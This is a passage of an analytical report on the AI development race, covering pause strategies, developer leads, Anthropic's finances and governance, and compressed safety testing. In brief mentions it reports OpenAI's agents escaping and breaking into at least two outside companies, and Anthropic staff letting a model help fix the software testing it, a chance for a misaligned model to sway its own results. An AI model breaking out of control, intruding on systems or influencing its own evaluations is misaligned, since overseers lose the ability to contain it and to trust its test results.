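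An early pause uses up months of lead that might be more useful later. The AI Futures Project itself argues that slowing down is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. But an agreement could provide far more time than any lead. Suppose a six-month pause raised the chance of a deal by 10 percentage points, and a deal would provide ten years. The pause would use up six months and gain 12 on average. If it raised the chance by only 2 points, it would gain less than three months, and it might have been better to save the six months for later. So the choice between Amodei's plan and Lifland's depends partly on how much a pause would raise the chance of a deal, which is a question about Chinese politics that neither can answer from a model.

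Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic should slow down whether or not its competitors do. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days each time would delay disaster by only 84 days. He also objected that Anthropic would adopt the longer wait only if its competitors did too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

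By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait for each of six generations would add up to about 18 months, several times the lead Anthropic usually has over its American rivals. Amodei would expect the company to lose most of its influence over the industry long before the 18 months were up. Häggström would accept that because he supports a strategy its advocates call SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in which a company would influence others by publicly refusing to go on. Neither side can point to a frontier developer that has tried it.

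### Rules that suit the leader

If the two grocers from the earlier example agreed to close on Sundays, both would earn more, but their customers would have fewer chances to shop, and antitrust law generally forbids competitors to make agreements of that kind. AI developers who agree to slow down could face the same objection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

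A common limit on the pace of AI development is especially attractive to the leading company because it keeps the companies in their present order and removes the risk that a rival will suddenly overtake it. Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of tech executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry write its own rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its competitors adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He also argues that Anthropic will revise the proposals when they get in its way. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose huge fines, but evaluators invited by a company have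 no such power behind them. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

The call for a law in November addresses part of this. Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a company's models, and admitting evaluators would no longer be voluntary. Karpf's broader objection still applies, because the head of a leading developer drafted the outline.

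### Telling a sincere company from a self-serving one

A company's action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to take it than a self-serving one. Suppose we initially think the company is equally likely to be either. If a sincere company would take some step 80 percent of the time and a self-serving one 40 percent, seeing the step raises the probability of sincerity to 67 percent. If both would take it 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 50 percent.

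Much of what people cite for or against Anthropic is close to the second case. Either kind of company might call for a slowdown while it was ahead, ask for rules it already met, and want to keep chips from China. The timing of the September essay is also weak evidence. Gibson (2026) noted in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that it appeared days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A company worried about its reputation would have wanted to respond, but a sincere executive might also have published then, because AI progress had sped up and OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer.

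Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The sale would count against a company that claimed to put caution before growth, but Anthropic claims that it needs to be at the frontier to do good, and staying there takes a great deal of money. This defense is also a weakness in Anthropic's theory, because it can justify almost anything that makes the company bigger.

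Amodei's positions on the law are more informative. A self-serving company would probably want Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

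He also wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's work. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to prevent or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. Amodei's November outline extends that power to training and internal use. Anthropic knew how such a power could hurt its business, because in June, as Parekh recounts, the government had pulled the company's best models off the market for twenty days. Still, it is easy to support a law that Congress may never pass, and the real test would come if a bill with these terms were close to a vote.

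Anthropic's voluntary steps involve a slightly greater sacrifice. Besides the two delays, Parekh reports, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capability researchers, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A purely self-serving leading company would be reluctant to move its best researchers. But Anthropic chose to wait 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 it recommends for everyone, and it calls these steps experiments. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much harm to profits.

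This record is consistent with a company that cares about safety and will make sacrifices for it, up to the point where it might lose the lead. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its commitment to safety if it kept to a limit that hurt its business after a rival had overtaken it, or if it asked for the same speed limit from second place. OpenAI and xAI did something like the latter when they endorsed the September essay while Anthropic, by Karpf's account, was winning.

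Proving that a company wants the rules for selfish reasons would not show that the rules are bad. In Gan's model, a common limit on how fast developers may go makes them all richer as well as safer, so even a company that cared only about money would ask for it. The antitrust objection would then be a reason for a government, rather than the companies, to set the limit.

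## How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

The case for racing depends on a lead that lasts, and Amodei's plan depends on one long enough to let the developer in front slow down. He estimates that a lead among American developers is usually at most a few months, and that their lead over China is 6 to 12 months. This is an insider's judgment, but outsiders can check it against the models that companies have released.

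### The gaps in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Near the end of 2025, Google had the top model at 154, followed by OpenAI at 152 and Anthropic at 150. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place at 169 and Google had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

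The top score rose by 20 points in a year, or about 1.7 points a month. At that rate, Google was a little less than two months behind in October, and Anthropic's five-point lead in November equaled about three months of progress. These estimates are rough because the scores have margins of error of several points, but they fit Amodei's "few months". Google fell from first place to third during the same year.

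Analysts measure larger gaps by finding when a leading model first reached a trailing model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, so comparing open and closed models is partly comparing China and the United States. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own private tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, as The Decoder reported.

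| Trailing model | Lag behind the best American closed models | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Chinese models, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China), spring 2026 | 8 months | The Decoder |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
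| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight), December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, which is half the low end of Amodei's range. The gap was 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights in November.

Chinese models do worse on some individual skills. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the top American models in math but was much further behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. DeepSeek's own report had rated the model about equal to American models far newer than the one CAISI matched it to. In July, American and British government testers ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a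 test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months fits results like these but is too long for the broad public tests.

A small difference in test scores doesn't show how long the trailing developer needs to catch up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap between the US and China at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But if one model gets 97 percent on a test and another gets 94, the second makes twice as many mistakes, and its developer might need a month or a year to halve them.

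### What six weeks are worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose two developers each have a model with a time horizon of 20 hours, and one of them stands still for six weeks. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, or 0.38 of a doubling, so the rival's time horizon grows to

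20 × 2^(1.38/3.6) ≈ 26 hours,

a gain of about 30 percent. If the first developer then resumes at the same speed as its rival, it stays six weeks behind and its rival's time horizon stays 30 percent longer.

The same formula gives a rough value for any lead. Three months is worth a factor of 1.8, six months a factor of 3.2 and a year a factor of 10. A given delay puts a developer further behind when progress is faster. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days over its whole record. At that pace, the rival would have gained only 16 percent during a six-week standstill.

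These percentages are less precise than they look. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It also had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do, and a different mix of tasks would have given a different trend. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but models are still much better at work a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that can do coding tasks that are 30 percent longer is not necessarily 30 percent more useful to a customer or an army.

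The example also assumes a complete standstill. Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training its next model, and its researchers kept working.

### Why leads shrink

A follower knows that something can be done, and often roughly how. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave, as Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021.

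Secrecy doesn't always hold a follower back for long. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier. DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on the method, so other developers could then start from DeepSeek's work.

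A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of this, but analysts said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that it wasn't the only explanation for the companies' progress. Chinese developers have also learned to do more with less computing power. Blocking access to American models to preserve an American lead would stop distillation but not these engineering improvements.

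Developers behave as if sharing information shortens their leads. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

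### What could make the next lead longer

The unredacted conclusions of that study are the best evidence that leads might start to grow. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

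Suppose a developer is three months ahead and does research k times as fast as a rival whose own speed doesn't change. After six months, its lead is

3 + 6 × (k − 1) months,

which is 9 months if k is 2. At the ends of METR's range, it is 4.8 and 15 months. But if the rival's AI speeds up its research just as much, the lead doesn't grow at all.

The evidence on whether rivals are keeping up is mixed. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by 24 points between late 2025 and November 2026, while OpenAI's had risen by 17 and Google's by 12 by October. Anthropic was improving faster, but it started in third place, so some of its gain may have been catching up. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is just one data point.

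Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In that case, the capability gap might become decisive even if the lead stayed at three months.

Scarce computing power should also favor the leader. Bogaart and colleagues found that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that the amount added each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would need a little over two years to reach America's present total. Yet Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, and they may run out of ways to do so. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models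 may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Unreleased models may already make the real gaps longer than the measured ones. The comparisons above all use release dates, but as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than it looks, unless its rivals do the same. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training on its answers.

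### Whether the first company stays first

OpenAI lost its early lead in selling AI to businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2023 OpenAI received 50 percent of what businesses spent on language models, while Anthropic received 12 percent and Google 7 percent. By the end of 2025, Menlo's estimates were 27 percent for OpenAI, 40 percent for Anthropic and 21 percent for Google.

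Revenue followed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's monthly sales were running at a rate of more than $20 billion a year, and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. By April 2026, Anthropic's figure had passed $30 billion, while OpenAI had reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. The companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so we can't be sure exactly when Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

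OpenAI kept more of its lead among ordinary users. In February 2026, it said that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, while Google was reporting 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Someone who likes ChatGPT has little reason to try a rival whose model is slightly better, but a company that spends millions on AI can test several models and pick the best one for each job.

Menlo found in mid-2025 that only 11 percent of the businesses it surveyed had switched suppliers in the past year, but spending was growing so fast that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI mainly by winning new business. That weakens the idea that an early leader can keep rivals from catching up, at least while most of the spending is still to come.

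The company with the best overall score doesn't necessarily sell the most. At the end of 2025, Google ranked first of the three on Epoch's index but third in Menlo's estimate of business spending. Anthropic ranked third on the index but first in spending, largely because programmers liked its models. A lead in a skill that customers pay for can therefore be worth more than a lead in the overall score.

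### First movers in other industries

Business researchers have long disagreed about whether it pays to be first. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described how a pioneer can stay ahead by learning faster than its rivals, patenting what it finds, buying up scarce resources, or making it expensive for customers to switch. They wrote that pioneers can also lose, because followers can copy at lower cost and wait to see what customers want, and because pioneers may be slow to respond when technology changes.

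AI developers have some of these advantages. For example, they reserve chips and electricity years ahead. But developers and their customers have made switching fairly easy, since a programmer can often send the same request to another company's model by changing a few lines of code.

Early studies found that pioneers held an average market share of around 30 percent. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis suspected the data were flawed because failed companies were missing and surviving ones could describe themselves as pioneers. In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), they used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10 percent.

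The companies that led each market when it began to grow did much better, with a failure rate of 8 percent and an average market share of 28 percent. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Chux, one of the pioneers, sold disposable diapers in the 1930s, decades before Procter & Gamble made them a mass product with Pampers.

These findings suggest that a company can't count on keeping a market simply because it got there first. But they don't settle whether a lead in AGI would last. Procter & Gamble had decades to catch up in diapers, where a better product doesn't help its maker design the next one. If AI lets a leader improve faster and faster, a follower may not have that much time.

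### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is a closer precedent for the strategic argument for racing. The United States first tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, the United States was the only country with the bomb, yet it did not dominate the world.

In 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected its terms. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviets also helped communists take power across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from going further, but historians disagree about how much.

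Part of the reason was that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States also had to be willing to attack first, and President Truman rejected calls for a preventive war.

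The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Even without Fuchs, the Soviets would have known that a bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the US government had published a long official account of how it made one. Followers in AI catch up in similar ways.

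AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make it either more or less decisive. AI is already helping to build its successors, while the American stockpile of bombs grew only as fast as factories could produce plutonium and uranium. AI might also offer a leader ways to win that Truman didn't have, such as disabling an enemy's weapons without killing millions of people, and a leader might find that much easier to order than a nuclear attack.

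On the other hand, four years is several times the lead the United States now has in AI, and no one has seen what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear power, whereas everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. The United States was also the only country with the bomb, while China already has AI models that can do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that when Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attack recent versions of the Firefox browser, it broke into six of them without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did this even though, by Mantell and Stewart's measure, it was six to seven months behind at cybersecurity.

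### Signs that a lead is becoming decisive

Fable 5.2 is a test of whether leads are getting longer. If China's open-weight developers stay about three months behind, one of them should match its score by February 2027. If no Chinese model has matched it by January 2028, the gap will be longer than any Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025. Among American companies, a lead of more than about six months would clearly break from the recent pattern.

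The leader's research speed would be an earlier sign of a growing lead. METR has studied acceleration closely at one company, but a lead will grow only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals, so evaluators would need to compare several developers at the same time. It would be especially worrying if a well-funded rival knew how a breakthrough worked and still couldn't reproduce it within a year, since the leader would then have an advantage that rivals can't overcome by copying.

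A long lead in AI could still have little military value. Evidence that a lead was becoming militarily decisive would have to go beyond better test scores. The leader's AI would have to beat a prepared opponent, for example by repeatedly breaking into well-defended military networks while keeping its own secure, or design weapons that factories could build in large numbers before a rival caught up.

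Outsiders might not see any of this in time. The strongest evidence would come from unreleased models and private research, and a company with a growing lead would have more reason to keep both secret.

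## Short-term pressures on companies and long-term costs

A developer that falls a few months behind can lose sales within a quarter, while the catastrophe it fears from racing may be years away or may never happen. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. His company's prospectus, which sought money to build more AI, warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Executives can believe such a warning and still race, because they have made commitments that they can keep only if the company grows.

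### Computing contracts

In a November 2 filing, Anthropic put its spending commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal 13 years of revenue. Some payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*). Without that $213.8 billion, the commitments still equal ten years of revenue.

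Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

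Fixed costs like these make a delay more damaging to profits. Suppose a company sells $100 billion of AI a year and owes $80 billion for computing. If releasing a model late cuts its sales by 10 percent, its profit falls by half, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

But the contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, not to train stronger models on them. In the first half of the year, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. In the third quarter, it also took on $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts at much higher prices, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic could pause some research, use the computers to serve customers and perhaps earn more for a while, but it would suffer once rivals had better models to sell. The contracts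 therefore discourage a year-long pause much more than a six-week one, especially since Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its listing.

Other developers have made similar bets. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast roughly $500 billion in combined capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, these three can pay for a bad year in AI with profits from advertising, shopping or cloud computing.

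Suppliers also have a stake in their customers' growth. At least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business, and the last two build models that compete with Claude. A slowdown that left Anthropic unable to pay would hurt these suppliers too. Many ordinary savers are also exposed, because roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

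### Investors and Anthropic's listing

On November 19, Anthropic raised $81 billion in a record IPO, selling shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous record was $75 billion, raised in June by SpaceX, the owner of xAI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

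Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so the new shareholders can't simply vote for more speed. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for chips and reduces the value of employees' shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

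Amodei announced the training delay eleven days after the listing. The share price rose about 8 percent early on and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That added about $260 billion to the company's value.

One day's share price is very weak evidence that investors reward caution. The Nasdaq rose 1.45 percent the same day, and Anthropic's shares had gained about 11 percent the Friday before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Over the weekend, rumors had spread that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Investors may have taken the rumors as a sign that Anthropic had a very strong unreleased model.

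Part of the news may also have been public already. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, to strengthen safeguards against theft, and the announcement may have referred to the same delay. The price might have risen further without the announcement. Investors who don't mind a six-week delay might still sell if a company stopped for a year.

### Staff who hold shares and can leave

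Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That would leave the seven founders with about $28 billion. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but a higher price also means more money for charity, so even a selfless founder could feel that pausing was costing good causes billions.

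Employees also have money at stake. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and rivals' offers of eight or nine figures to top engineers. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares loses money if a pause lowers the share price, and can move to a competitor that hasn't paused. Other employees leave because they think AI companies are going too fast, as Jacob Coxon did.

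OpenAI provides the clearest example of employees' power. On November 17, 2023, its board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them while waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

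This shows that staff and investors together can defeat a board. We don't know how much the staff acted out of financial interest, since the board had explained very little and many employees liked Altman. The board also didn't give the speed of AI development as its reason for firing him. But directors who tried to stop a profitable training run would have to win over both staff and investors.

### Customers and rivals' release dates

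Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz thinks one reason for the slowdown was that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Still, revenue rose by more than $5 billion during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, so a few months of weaker models did not ruin the company.

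Anthropic seems to expect a much heavier penalty for falling behind in future. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that it believes it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. In the November filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Competition for customers is therefore pushing Anthropic toward the activity that Amodei most wants the law to slow.

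Rivals can also influence when a company releases a model. In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. The Verge reported that competition had brought the release forward. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week.

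### How a distant catastrophe shrinks

Companies usually give future money less weight than present money, which economists call discounting. If a decision adds a probability q of losing L in T years, its cost in today's money at an annual discount rate r is

qL / (1 + r)^T.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. Racing would earn it an extra $20 billion now, but would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that made it worthless. The expected loss from that added risk is $50 billion before discounting. The table shows the loss's value today.

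| Discount rate | Disaster in 3 years | Disaster in 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | $45.8 billion | $37.2 billion |
| 15% | $32.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 30% | $22.8 billion | $3.6 billion |

Racing is profitable whenever the figure is below $20 billion, so the company should race if the disaster is ten years away and the company's discount rate is 15 percent or more. If the disaster is three years away, the company should hold back at all three rates. Discounting alone therefore can't explain the haste of executives who expect superintelligence within a few years, which fits Gan's finding that impatience accounts for little of the race.

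A short tenure has a similar effect. An executive with a 20 percent chance of leaving each year has an 11 percent chance of still being there in ten years. If that executive cares only about what happens before leaving, the $37.2 billion in the table shrinks to $4 billion. Tenure matters more for bankruptcies and scandals than for extinction, which would also kill executives who had left. Founders who control most of the votes can also expect to stay longer than hired managers.

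Limited liability shrinks shareholders' share of the loss much further. Suppose the disaster in the example would cost the world $20 trillion. The added risk then costs the world $1 trillion on average, but shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is still $50 billion. Discounted at 15 percent a year over ten years, that comes to $12.4 billion, and it would be the same if the disaster were ten times worse.

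Some shareholders have more to lose because they also own shares in other companies. A pension fund invested in thousands of companies would suffer if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy, so it might prefer slower AI development to a slightly richer AI company. But it has little say in a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

Heavy obligations make limited liability more dangerous. A company that owes $80 billion might have to choose between two plans. The cautious plan would leave it with $70 billion, all of which would go to its creditors. The reckless plan has a 30 percent chance of producing $150 billion and otherwise produces nothing. Shareholders would get an average of $21 billion from the reckless plan and nothing from the cautious one, even though the reckless plan is worth only $45 billion on average. Anthropic is far from this position, but a developer could reach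 it if it had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing and its growth stopped.

Insurance could make developers pay for some of the future loss now, because insurers charge risky companies higher premiums. But Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody charges developers today for damage beyond what they and their insurers could pay.

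### Less time for safety tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, instead of the months they had previously been given. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, which examined the company's o3 model that month, also said it had relatively little time.

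The Washington Post had reported something similar about GPT-4o. According to its sources, OpenAI pressed its safety team to finish the main tests for catastrophic risk in a week, and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In a later example, Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to help fix the software that was testing it. A misaligned model could have exploited this to influence its own test results. Anthropic did not think this model had posed a significant risk.

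Google's case is weaker evidence. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report only weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. The public got the safety information late, but if Google's account is right, the testing may have lasted as long as planned.

These reports are good evidence that some tests became shorter and that some staff felt rushed. They are weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because the evidence for that is mostly anonymous sources and release dates close to a rival's. Shorter testing also didn't necessarily make the models more dangerous, since automated tests can check more in a day than people once checked in a week, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. But automation doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people may find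 only after weeks of using a model. Policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival advances add to the pressure.

### What could hold a company back

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. This gives directors legal protection if they put safety before profit, but the law doesn't specify how much profit they should give up. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic was moving too fast could not. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since October 2025. xAI began with a similar one but had dropped it by May 2024. No developer is known to have slowed down because of this status, and directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom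 to delay a product.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks more powerful. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written under a pseudonym shortly before the listing, reports that the Trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant and Amodei could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. There is no public record of the Trust changing a decision about speed, and Amodei announced the November delay as the company's own choice.

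OpenAI has a safety committee that can stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, even though Anthropic has overtaken it in revenue and on Epoch's index. OpenAI can avoid the obligation by deciding that a rival is too far from AGI or has the wrong values. The promise would also be hard to apply when several companies are a few months apart, because OpenAI would have no clear leader to help.

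Lawsuits have changed products. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but introduced parental controls within weeks. There is no sign that the case slowed the training of new models. Courts are also best at compensating harms that have already happened and that a company can afford to pay for, so they are poorly suited to dealing with the worst harms.

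Reputation may have mattered more. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its agents had broken into at least two outside companies. Embarrassment could have contributed to the pause, but so could fear of another break-in. Anthropic announced its delay soon after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and after more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing. Amodei said the delay was proactive and no incident had caused it. He may also have wanted to answer the critics, but nothing he has published shows that they changed the date.

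## How national security and commercial interest push on each other

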